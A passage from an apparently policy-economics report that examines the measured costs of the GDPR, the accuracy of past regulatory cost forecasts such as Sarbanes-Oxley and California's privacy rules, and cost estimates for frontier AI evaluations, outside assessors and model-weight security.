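The cloud figures can illustrate this. Suppose a firm stores 100 units of data at €1 each. The law raises the full cost of each unit to €1.22, and the firm cuts back to 77 units:

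1. Its total cost for data falls from €100 to about €94, so its budget looks €6 better.
2. On the 77 units it still stores, it pays €0.22 more each, or about €17.
3. It gave up 23 units that were worth at least €1 each to it, or it would not have stored them before, and less than €1.22, or it would have kept them. If they were worth €1.11 on average, it lost €0.11 on each, or about €2.50.
4. The law therefore costs it about €19.50.

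A good survey would find the €17. The remaining €2.50 is small because the firm drops the least valuable data first. The same reasoning applies to the cloud study, where manufacturers cut storage the most, by about 40% on the logarithmic measure, although their estimated rise in the cost of data was the smallest. Demirer and colleagues suggest that data and computing matter less to manufacturers' overall production, so they can use less of both without losing much. A large fall in activity is therefore weak evidence of a large cost.

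Recorded website traffic is another measure of lost activity, but it overstates the loss. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, Goldberg and colleagues found that page views and online sales revenue fell by 12% at websites using Adobe's analytics software. Part of that fall comes from visits that still happened but went unrecorded, because some visitors refused to let websites record them after the GDPR. Frey and Presidente cite the same research as finding that revenue fell by only 0.6%.

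Some of the lost traffic may be real and lasting. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares websites under the law with a weighted mix of other websites whose usage had followed a similar path beforehand. Usage continued to fall during the first wave of enforcement actions, well after the compliance deadline. This pattern is more consistent with websites finding it harder to attract new visitors without personal data than with visitors leaving because of consent pop-ups.

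### Products never made

The best-known estimate of lost products comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

Janßen and colleagues argue that success is hard to predict, so a fall in the number of new apps removes future hits as well as apps that nobody would have wanted. They found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as large a percentage as the total. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that having fewer apps to choose from would eventually reduce the benefit users get from the Play Store by about a third.

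A serious weakness of this study is that it has no comparison group, because the law applied to any app with users in the EU. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google caused most of the drop. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, its first large removal in ten years. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law and had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

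The GDPR also covered apps in Apple's store, so that store is not an ordinary comparison group. But a law that removed a third of the apps from one store should have had a visible effect on the other. The reply makes the one-third figure unusable as an estimate of the law's effect. To a lesser degree, it also weakens the estimate for new apps, because Google was tightening its checks on new apps and changing how its store's search ranked them at about the same time.

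Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and Google's clear-out does not affect their answers in the same way. One developer in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already finished. These are shares of developers, so they don't measure the share of apps the law removed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

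A developer who finishes an app but never releases it loses the money already spent on it and the expected profit. The closest term in the cost formula is the cost of delay, if an abandoned product is treated as one delayed forever. The loss to people who would have used the app is also a cost of the law, but not part of the developer's compliance cost.

Privacy rules can also prevent products from being developed by discouraging investors from funding companies. Frey and Presidente cite research by Jia, Jin and Wagman that found that venture capital and angel investment in technology companies fell after the GDPR. According to the University of East Anglia, the fall was largest when the company and its main investor were in different countries. Researchers can't survey start-ups that were never founded, so the only available evidence on this loss comes from comparing whole markets. Some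 of these comparisons find no effect. For example, Zhuo and colleagues, cited by Janßen and colleagues, compared countries covered by the GDPR with countries that were not, and found no short-term effect on agreements between internet networks to connect to each other.

### Why small firms pay more

The evidence that smaller firms bear more of the burden is stronger than the evidence on the size of the burden. Demirer and colleagues sorted European firms into five groups by number of employees and estimated that the cost of data rose by 29%, 27%, 23%, 19% and 14%, from the smallest firms to the largest. Koski and Valmari found that small and medium-sized data-intensive firms did worst on profits, and the study of online usage found that the losses were concentrated among smaller websites.

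Fixed costs make the difference larger than the cloud figures suggest. A data protection officer who costs €100,000 a year (an invented figure) would account for 10% of spending at a firm that spends €1 million a year and 0.01% at one that spends €1 billion. Large companies can also afford specialists, and Frey and Presidente cite research suggesting that they get people's consent more easily. They note that Facebook added about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law.

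Some comparisons find no difference. Frey and Presidente found that small and large firms lost about the same when they measured size by sales, but that small firms' profits fell by about two points more when they measured it by number of employees. They warn that their database contains too few small firms to settle the question. Koski and Valmari found no significant difference in profit margins between very large European companies and very large American ones. They point out that the American companies often had European customers and had to comply too, so the result does not show that the law cost these companies nothing.

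Some large companies may have gained. Frey and Presidente cite several studies that found the market for web technology became more concentrated after the GDPR, as websites shared data with fewer outside companies. Some of these studies reported that the fall in data sharing was temporary.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a recent overview, concludes that the measured costs of the GDPR are smaller than the rhetoric on either side suggests, and treats the uneven effect on small and large firms as the robust finding. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law allows. The cloud study left out multinationals, so its data don't show how far its average overstates the percentage for the very largest companies.

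### Fewer breaches

Privacy rules can also save companies money. Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, studied 1,013 American firms, comparing those that the GDPR exposed to new duties with those in healthcare, banking and insurance, which already worked under strict data protection laws. Exposed firms invested more after the law and became less likely to report a data breach. This amounted to about ten fewer breaches a year and up to 34 million fewer leaked records. Dealing with those leaks would have cost the firms between $205 million and $561 million a year.

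The same companies lost between 0.7% and 1.1% of their market value, relative to the others, in the week the law became enforceable. The university estimates the total loss at $42 billion to $76 billion. If the savings from avoided breaches lasted forever and investors discounted them at 5% a year, they would be worth 20 times the yearly amount, or about $4 billion to $11 billion, which is between a twentieth and a quarter of the loss.

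The loss in market value is a doubtful measure of cost, however. Investors had known the date for two years, so share prices should already have reflected most of the expected expense. The fall that week could reflect only what still surprised them, or unrelated news. Motoki and Pinto also found that the exposed firms' sales grew about six percentage points more slowly after the law, while Frey and Presidente found no effect on sales. A lasting slowdown of that size should reduce a company's value by much more than 1%. Either investors expected it to be brief, or the exposed industries differed from healthcare, banking and insurance in ways unrelated to privacy.

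The estimated savings include only the companies' own expenses, not the harm to people whose records would have leaked. Users also gained in ways that are hard to price. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

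## How accurate past cost forecasts were

Economists could measure the GDPR's costs after it took effect, but anyone estimating the cost of a new AI law has to do so in advance, often starting from an official forecast. Researchers have estimated how inaccurate such forecasts are by comparing the forecast and observed costs of older rules. The main comparisons cover pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, not software.

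### The record

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast and observed costs for 28 rules, most of them from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Their 1999 working paper gives a result for each of 25 rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the observed cost came within 25% of it, or within the range the agency had given.

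The Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* applied the 25% test to 47 federal rules. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) applied it to eight. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), but could judge the total cost of only three.

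| Review | Rules | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, working paper | 25 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 47 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Morgenstern | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

In every review, forecasts were too high more often than too low, and few were close. In the working paper, 5 of 19 were about right, as were 12 of 40 in the 2005 report.

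The reviews also overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem. The 2005 report took nine of its rules from Harrington and colleagues, and five of Morgenstern's six overestimates were efficiency standards for household appliances. Reviewers can also disagree about the same rule. In 1986 the EPA banned a weedkiller called dinoseb and forecast that peanut farmers would lose about $70 million in the first year. It then let them use a cheaper weedkiller, and by one estimate they saved about $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues classed the forecast as too high, but the Office of Management and Budget classed it as too low, noting that nobody had estimated how much of the crop farmers lost by switching to a weaker product.

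The size of the errors matters more to an estimator than how many there were. In the 2005 report, 31 forecasts either passed the 25% test or have a stated error size. Of these, 24 were within a factor of two of the observed cost. The other seven were all too high, by factors of 2.1 to 24, and three of those were for pesticide bans. But the report doesn't give the size of seven of its 12 underestimates, so some of those may have been large.

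In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) could find only 18 rules, from four countries, with usable figures for both forecast and observed total cost. The forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the observed cost to 11 times that cost.

### Whether forecasts are biased

Simpson argues that frequent overestimates don't show that officials exaggerate, or that an estimator should lower their forecasts. Suppose a type of rule costs $10 million nine times out of ten and $110 million the tenth time. The average is $20 million. An official who forecasts $20 million every time will be right on average but too high in nine cases out of ten.

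The average ratio of forecast to observed cost can mislead in the same way. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and an official forecasts 100. The forecast is twice the cost in the first case and two-thirds of it in the second, so the average ratio is 1.33 although the forecast is unbiased.

Simpson tested for bias by fitting a line through his 18 pairs of forecast and observed costs. Observed cost rose by about 95 cents for each extra dollar of forecast cost, which is statistically indistinguishable from a dollar. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78 cents to $1.11, so a moderate bias in either direction remains possible. The EPA reviewed four of its own rules and called the evidence "insufficient to draw broad conclusions" about how it estimates costs. That is a fair description of the whole literature, which gives estimators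 no good reason to cut an official forecast by default.

### Why forecasts miss

A rule's total cost is its cost per unit, such as a factory or a tonne of pollution, multiplied by the number of units. Harrington and colleagues found that the EPA and OSHA overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. The agencies overestimated total costs mainly because they overestimated how much pollution or exposure their rules would remove.

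One cause of inaccurate forecasts was a wrong baseline. The EPA's forecasts for its acid rain programme missed about two million tons of sulphur dioxide cuts that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation let power plants buy cleaner coal. Fraas and colleagues found baseline errors in eight of the 13 rules they studied, more than any other kind of error.

OSHA's 1978 limits on lead also cost less than forecast, because companies did not fully comply. OSHA expected factories to install new equipment, but they mostly gave workers protective gear, and in 1994 the air still contained more lead than the rule allowed. Lowering a forecast of developers' costs because of such cases assumes that developers will break the law.

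New techniques also lowered costs. When analysts first forecast the cost of phasing out CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute HFC-134a. Five years later, most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. Car makers facing limits on paint fumes changed the paint, often across all their factories at once, instead of installing expensive filters. For ten of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, companies complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected.

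Forecasts can also be wrong because a technology doesn't develop as expected. The EPA's forecast for a rule requiring renewable fuel assumed that producers would make ethanol from grasses and farm waste on a large scale, which they never managed to do. Morgenstern reports research that used the price of tradable fuel credits as an upper limit on the rule's cost. At their peak in 2013, those prices were up to 15 times the EPA's estimate, though speculation probably explains some of the gap.

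The remaining causes come from how agencies work. They often soften a rule in the last days before publishing it, without updating the forecast. They may deliberately choose a high figure in case a company challenges the rule in court. Companies also complain when a forecast is too low but have no reason to when it is too high, so agencies mostly correct forecasts that are too low.

The construction projects Flyvbjerg studied show the opposite pattern, usually costing more than planned. Harrington and colleagues point to a difference in incentives. An agency and its contractor both want a project to go ahead, so neither gains from a high estimate, while companies facing a rule have reason to argue for one. Estimators therefore shouldn't add the typical overrun on a bridge or railway to the cost forecast for a rule.

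Both forecasts and later measurements usually leave out some costs, including managers' attention and disrupted production. Harrington and colleagues cite studies that compared factories' reported spending on pollution control with their total costs. For each extra dollar of reported spending, total costs rose by up to $12 in one study and by 80 cents in another. A forecast can therefore match the measured cost and still miss much of the burden, particularly where a rule's main cost is delay.

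### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

One of the best-known underestimates involves the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial law that Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls (the checks that keep a company's accounts correct) every year, and an outside auditor to report on that assessment.

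In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, forecast an average cost of about $91,000 per company per year, excluding auditors' fees. In early 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of senior finance managers, surveyed 217 companies about their first year of compliance and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million each: $1.34 million on their own staff, $1.72 million on outside help and software, and $1.30 million on extra audit fees.

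The surveyed cost is 48 times the forecast, but the comparison is unfair to the SEC. The companies surveyed had average revenues of about $5 billion, while the SEC's average covered thousands of much smaller companies. Without the audit fees, the ratio falls to about 34. The association's members also wanted lighter rules, which gave them a reason to overstate costs, but differences in size and motive are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Companies had also underestimated their own costs. When the association surveyed them in mid-2004, many had already started the work, and they expected to spend an average of $3.14 million. The later survey's average was 39% higher.

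The wording of the law explains much of this. It required an "adequate" control structure without saying which controls a company needed, and the detailed standard for auditors came out only in 2004, after the SEC had made its forecast. Auditors had a new regulator inspecting their work, and under other sections of the Act, chief executives and finance chiefs could go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. Both groups therefore had a personal reason to document more than the law required.

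In 2007 the SEC published guidance for managers, and the auditors' regulator replaced its standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that the average cost for companies subject to both parts of section 404 had fallen 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the guidance. The finance managers' association had already reported a drop from $4.36 million to $2.9 million between the first year and 2006, as companies finished the one-off work.

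### California's privacy forecasts

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, took effect in January 2020. The state's official assessment in 2019 put the initial cost of complying at up to $55 billion, about 1.8% of the state's yearly output. It assumed a cost of $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. It also estimated that the detailed regulations the state was writing under the law would add $467 million to $16.5 billion over ten years to the cost of the law itself. The top of that range is 35 times the bottom, so it would be almost impossible to prove the forecast wrong by measuring the cost later.

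In 2024 the state's privacy agency forecast the cost of a further set of rules. The first-year total was about $3.4 billion, including $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits, $835 million for rules on automated decisions and $207 million for risk assessments. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains how the economists calculated the last of these:

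1. From talks with people in the industry, they estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year.
2. They priced each hour at $56.40, the plain average of a clerk's, a compliance officer's and a lawyer's wages. That made $6,768 per business.
3. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to do an assessment, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100%. The totals were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million.
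4. They averaged the three totals to get $207 million.

The published figure omits a fourfold range that comes entirely from uncertainty about whom the rule covers. The wage is also doubtful, since Rinehart notes that an outside cybersecurity consultant charges about $148 an hour, which would bring the cost of the 120 hours to $17,760.

In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules on automated decisions to cover mainly systems that replace human judgement rather than assist it. Its staff cut the first-year cost forecast from $834 million to $143 million, and expected that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer be. The first forecast was not necessarily wrong, but it was for a draft that never took effect, so it doesn't estimate the cost of the narrower rules.

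### Asking language models for a second opinion

Rinehart suspected that official forecasts were too low. To test this, he asked three language models to each act as a compliance officer at a company subject to a rule and estimate how many hours the work would take. He did this for California's rules and for a federal proposal that would have required developers of advanced AI models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

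| First-year hours per company | Official | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 400–580, with Grok | 400–580, with Claude | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–640 | 480–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reports on advanced AI | 333 | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |

Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours needed for risk assessments were three to five times the official figure. All three models' estimates of the work in later years were also much higher than the state's. Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate the work required, but acknowledged that the models' numbers were only a "gut check".

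His test shows how far the models' estimates are from the officials', but not which are right, because nobody has observed how many hours the work takes. The models' estimates also vary, from 90 to 580 hours for risk assessments. Claude's and Grok's estimates are not independent, since their makers trained them on much of the same text, which probably includes companies' complaints about regulation. Asking a model to play a compliance officer may also raise its estimate, because a compliance officer's job is to find compliance work.

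Part of the gap on the federal rule may come from the number of companies Rinehart divided by. The Commerce Department estimated 5,000 hours in total for "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. If only five companies had to report, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer.

In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart repeated the exercise with four models on a bill about automated decisions. The estimated cost per company over ten years ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Some of that 13-fold gap is because the lowest figure is for a company that uses an automated decision system and the highest is for one that develops it.

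To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to ask the models to estimate the cost of old rules whose actual cost is now known. The models' training data probably covers what Sarbanes-Oxley ended up costing, so the test would need obscure rules, or ones whose costs became known after the models were trained. Until someone does this, a model's estimate is most useful for finding tasks that an official list has left out.

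There is better evidence that official hour counts are unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 GAO review of 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### How wide a range to allow

For a rule with clear duties and familiar methods, a reasonable range for the actual cost is half to double the official forecast. In the 2005 report, actual costs fell within that range for about three-quarters of the forecasts whose error is known. Some features of a rule justify a wider range.

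Vague duties are a sign that a forecast is too low. Sarbanes-Oxley is the largest example. Harrington and colleagues describe smaller ones in EPA waste rules, whose forecasts left out items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps because officials were unsure whether the rules covered them. Officials later decided that the rules did, and the EPA then exempted the items, saving an estimated $200 million. A requirement for outside auditors is another sign, since a forecast may omit their fees and they may set their own standard after it is finished. Personal liability is probably a third, but the evidence for it here comes mostly from Sarbanes-Oxley, which had all three features, and nobody can separate their effects. A fourth sign is a duty that depends on a technique nobody has yet made work, as in the renewable fuel rule.

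Cost forecasts are more likely to be too high when companies can choose a cheaper way to comply. Harrington and colleagues studied eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and the forecast was too high for seven. Economists like such rules and may prefer to study the successful ones. But the EPA came to a similar view when it reappraised its rule on mercury from power plants, stressing the importance of letting companies choose how to comply, according to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022).

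| Type of rule | Range around the forecast | Range for a $2 million forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clear duties, familiar methods | Half to double | $1 million to $4 million |
| Room for cheaper methods | One-fifth to double | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Vague duties, outside auditors or personal liability | Half to ten times | $1 million to $20 million |

The limits of one-fifth and ten times the forecast are judgements. Forecasts for cotton dust limits and small air conditioners were five to seven times too high, so one-fifth is a reasonable lower limit. Simpson's worst underestimate was by a factor of about five. The renewable fuel rule and Sarbanes-Oxley exceeded their forecasts by much more, though both comparisons exaggerate the error. An estimator should first check whether the forecast omits a whole category of cost, such as audit fees, and add it before applying any range.

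Frontier AI laws often combine these features. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, which leaves room for cheap methods, while the EU Code's outside evaluators and "adequate" testing time make costs above the forecast more likely. Applying both adjustments to a whole law would give a range from one-fifth to ten times the forecast, which is too wide to be much use. It is better to forecast each duty separately and widen the range only where a duty's wording justifies it.

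Errors in separate forecasts can partly cancel out. Simpson describes eight Dutch environmental rules from the late 1980s. The forecast was too high for five of them, but the combined forecast of just over €12 billion was only 13% above the observed cost. Errors cancel out only when they are unrelated. A vague definition of "incident" or "model" in an AI law could raise the costs of testing, documentation and reporting together.

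## Direct cost estimates for frontier AI safety practices

Forecasting the cost of a rule requires estimating the staff, time and equipment needed to comply. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, was an early attempt to do this for the largest AI models. EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and the paper estimated the cost of complying with an article of the European Parliament's draft, which The Future Society considered the strictest proposed text. The final Act is worded differently but still requires evaluations and technical documentation.

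### About €1 million for a GPT-4-scale model

The Future Society priced three tasks for a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-4:

| Task | Cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluation by the developer's own staff | €507,500 | 0.11% |
| Evaluation by outsiders | €160,900 | 0.04% |
| Documentation and a quality management system | €360,000 | 0.08% |
| Total | €1.03 million | 0.22% |

The Future Society estimated that the internal work for the smallest model it considered would take five people three months. Three would work in legal and operations at €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers at about €425,000 a year, the highest salary it could find. It assumed that the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training computation, so it would take 4.2 months for GPT-4.

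An outside evaluation costs about €92,000. This covers ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in other fees, and the developer's staff who help the evaluators for a month. The Future Society put the chance that a model of GPT-4's size would fail and need a second evaluation at 75%, so the expected cost is 1.75 times as high.

The €457 million investment consists of €289 million for 25,000 chips, €124 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year of staff and €2 million for electricity. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, compliance costs €820,000, or 1.34% of the €61 million investment. For one trained with 10²⁶, it costs €1.4 million, or 0.07% of €2 billion. The percentage falls because the investment grows 33-fold between these models while the compliance cost less than doubles.

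### How well the 0.22% holds up

The Future Society left out safety work that developers already did, such as training models to avoid harmful speech. This follows the definition of compliance cost, but it means the 0.22% figure doesn't cover the full cost of making a model safe.

Counting the full price of the chips as an investment in one model makes the compliance percentage much smaller. The Future Society argued that developers are limited by money for chips, and that cloud companies often cannot rent out enough chips at once. This approach is reasonable for a new company raising money for its first model, but an established developer will use the same chips again. If the hardware lasts four years and GPT-4 uses it for one of those years, the model's share of the hardware cost is €103 million. The total investment then falls to about €147 million, and compliance rises to 0.7% of that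 total, or 2.5% of staff costs alone.

The estimate also leaves out security upgrades, delay and computing for tests. It covers the fee for a second evaluation after a model fails, but not the work of fixing the model in between, which could easily cost more than both evaluations.

The Future Society used its result to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to want a low figure, but most of its staffing assumptions were generous for 2023. If the developer needed ten times as much internal evaluation, the total would be €5.6 million, still only 1.2% of the investment. The estimate's omissions are a bigger problem than its staffing assumptions.

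Frontier models have also become more expensive since 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost grows about 14-fold in three years. The paper estimates that training programmes for 2026 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

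The Future Society's estimate for the largest model it considers is about $1.5 million. That is 0.03–0.05% of the price of such a cluster, but 0.5% of a $300 million training programme. The estimate still uses staff costs assumed in 2023, which may also have risen.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

A much larger number, 17%, also circulates as the cost of the EU AI Act. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. The 17% applies to an "AI unit", meaning €170,000 worth of AI development. The study took that value from web pages that priced a custom AI system at $100,000 to $300,000.

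They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness. The yearly cost for one unit came to €29,277:

- €10,977 for 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour
- €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee
- €5,000 for security testing
- €500 for extra data

The yearly cost is 17.22% of the €170,000 one-time cost of developing a system, so the percentage is awkward to apply to a system that stays in use for several years.

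The 17% figure applies to a company that does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues then estimated how much of the work companies would do anyway. They ranked industries by how intensively they used data, and assumed that IT, the most data-intensive, already did half the work and that the others would catch up over time. On these assumptions, the average cost would fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. This estimate is less certain than its precision suggests because it depends on the assumed one-half for IT.

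The 17% figure can also be too low because it excludes outside legal advice and certification, which the researchers put at €16,800 to €23,000 per unit. A company that had done nothing to comply and needed a certificate would pay 27–31% of its development cost, not counting a quality management system.

### From one product to a whole economy

The qualifications dropped away as others repeated the number. A headline in a legal news service, DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, continued "of total AI investment costs". Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the bill at €31 billion over five years. That matches one row of the study by Renda and colleagues, in which every AI system in the EU is subject to the rules and no company does any of the work already. Adding up the study's yearly figures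 for 2021 to 2025 gives very different totals for its other cases:

| What the total covers | Higher market forecast | Lower market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, no existing practice | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All AI, existing practice subtracted | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 10% of AI, existing practice subtracted | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

The largest total is 30 times the smallest. All the totals start in 2021, although the researchers assumed the law would take effect in 2022.

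CEPS also complained that Mueller had treated whole sectors, such as education, as high-risk when the draft law covered only particular uses, such as software that grades students. It guessed that his €400,000 figure for a small company was the highest set-up cost of a quality management system plus a year's upkeep.

Both numbers are still in use. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives 17% as the most the Act would add to the development costs of the systems it affects, which is close to the original meaning. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) puts the added cost at up to 17% of "the total expense of an AI system". Both papers also repeat the €400,000 figure. DIGITALEUROPE's 2026 article in The Parliament Magazine repeated the €31 billion figure in its headline, along with Mueller's other claim in the text, that the law could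 cut AI investment by about a fifth.

The critics fairly questioned the 10% share, which was an assumption. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed it in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because the law defined high-risk systems broadly. ITIF also noted that Mueller's total left out investment that the law would deter. A share above 10% could be reasonable, but nothing in the study supports 100%.

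The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimates one-time costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per application, recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000, and verification costs of €3,000 to €7,500. The one-time and recurring costs total €11,000 to €15,000, about half or less of the €29,277 that the Commission's own consultants estimated.

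### The UK's version

*Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the British government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, estimates that a rule like the EU's would cost a large company £28,252 per high-risk product and a smaller one £33,906. That is 19–22% of the same €170,000 unit, which appears to confirm the 17% figure.

Frontier Economics' estimate isn't independent of the EU study, because it uses that study's figures for hours, extra staff and security testing, with the wage changed to £30.35 an hour. Frontier Economics then halved the cost of the requirements, from £26,345 to £13,173, because it assumed that AI companies were as well prepared as the IT sector in the EU study. Certification makes up more than half of the final figure, but the 17% excludes it.

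Frontier Economics also estimated that 8% of British AI companies would fall into the high-risk category, close to the disputed 10%. But it based this on government officials' assumptions, including that 40% of companies in high-risk sectors would be covered, so the two estimates agree partly because people made similar guesses.

None of these percentages applies to a frontier model. Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs so that they could multiply a percentage by the size of the market. For products worth about €170,000, the assumption may be roughly true. For a GPT-4-scale model, 17% would be €79 million, 76 times The Future Society's estimate. At the study's wage of €32 an hour, that sum would pay about 1,350 people for a year to meet five requirements for one model.

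### Evaluation staff and computing

Testing a model requires researchers to design the tests and computing power to run them. Staff costs are easy to calculate once someone has decided how many people the law requires. A hypothetical team of 50 would cost €21 million a year at The Future Society's top salary, but The Future Society allowed for less than two person-years per model.

The computing cost of testing a model depends on how intensively it is tested. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of less than $2 each. In each run, one of nine models worked as an agent on a task from one of nine sets. A single pass through GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model. Another project found that costs on identical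 tasks varied 33-fold, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools.

Cheap runs can miss what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that letting models use more computing changed which tasks they could solve and how fast AI seemed to be improving. The institute had reported in March 2026 that tests with modest limits on computing understated models' hacking abilities. If a developer gave each of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs a hundred times as much computing, the bill would rise from $40,000 to $4 million.

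This is consistent with *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, an undated talk whose speaker estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The speaker also noted that the price of using a capability drops quickly after it first appears. Repeating last year's tests therefore gets cheaper, but a law that requires developers to look for new dangers makes them test the newest capabilities, which are the most expensive to use.

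Developers pay less than list price to run their own models. When computing is scarce, though, the real cost to them is the value of the research they could have done or the customers they could have served with it.

A few million dollars is still small for a frontier developer. For the invented company in the first section, $4 million is 0.08% of its $5 billion annual research spending. The cost would become significant only if the law required testing at this scale for every updated version, or if the tests had to run for weeks on a large part of a cluster.

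### Outside assessors

The Future Society's estimate of ten expert-days per evaluation, or $30,000 at $3,000 a day, now looks low. Six assessors, the number of METR staff with employee-like access at Anthropic, would work 120 days in total over the 20 working days that the EU Code gives as an example. That would cost $360,000 at the same rate, 12 times the estimate. Keeping all six on site for a 220-day working year would cost about $4 million.

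These estimates are guesses at a market price. The Future Society noted that academics and non-profits were doing most outside evaluations, so the amounts developers paid did not show what a commercial service would cost. Assessors would probably charge more if a law suddenly required an outside assessment of every large model, because few people have the skills to do one. The shortage of Common Criteria validators suggests the same risk.

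The cost also depends on how much the assessors can see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only use the model and know very little about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and receive comprehensive information.

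The lowest level of access costs a developer almost nothing beyond an account and some computing. At the highest level, its engineers have to prepare tools and documents, supervise the outside evaluators and protect trade secrets. Examining a model's internals may also mean giving more people access to its weights, which makes the weights harder to protect, so the costs of outside evaluation and security should be estimated together. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so the cost could fall anywhere between these levels.

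### Protecting model weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the fourth and fifth the most capable states. The fifth should also stop attacks that such a state treats as a top priority. RAND's researchers thought that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need government help to do so.

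The scale can't be converted directly into dollars. The nearest official forecast is the US Defense Department's for Level 3 of CMMC, its cybersecurity rule for contractors. Level 3 is also meant to defend against highly capable attackers. The department forecast that a larger company would spend $21.1 million on one-time engineering and $4.1 million a year after that. Over five years, this averages $8.3 million a year, or 0.17% of $5 billion in research spending.

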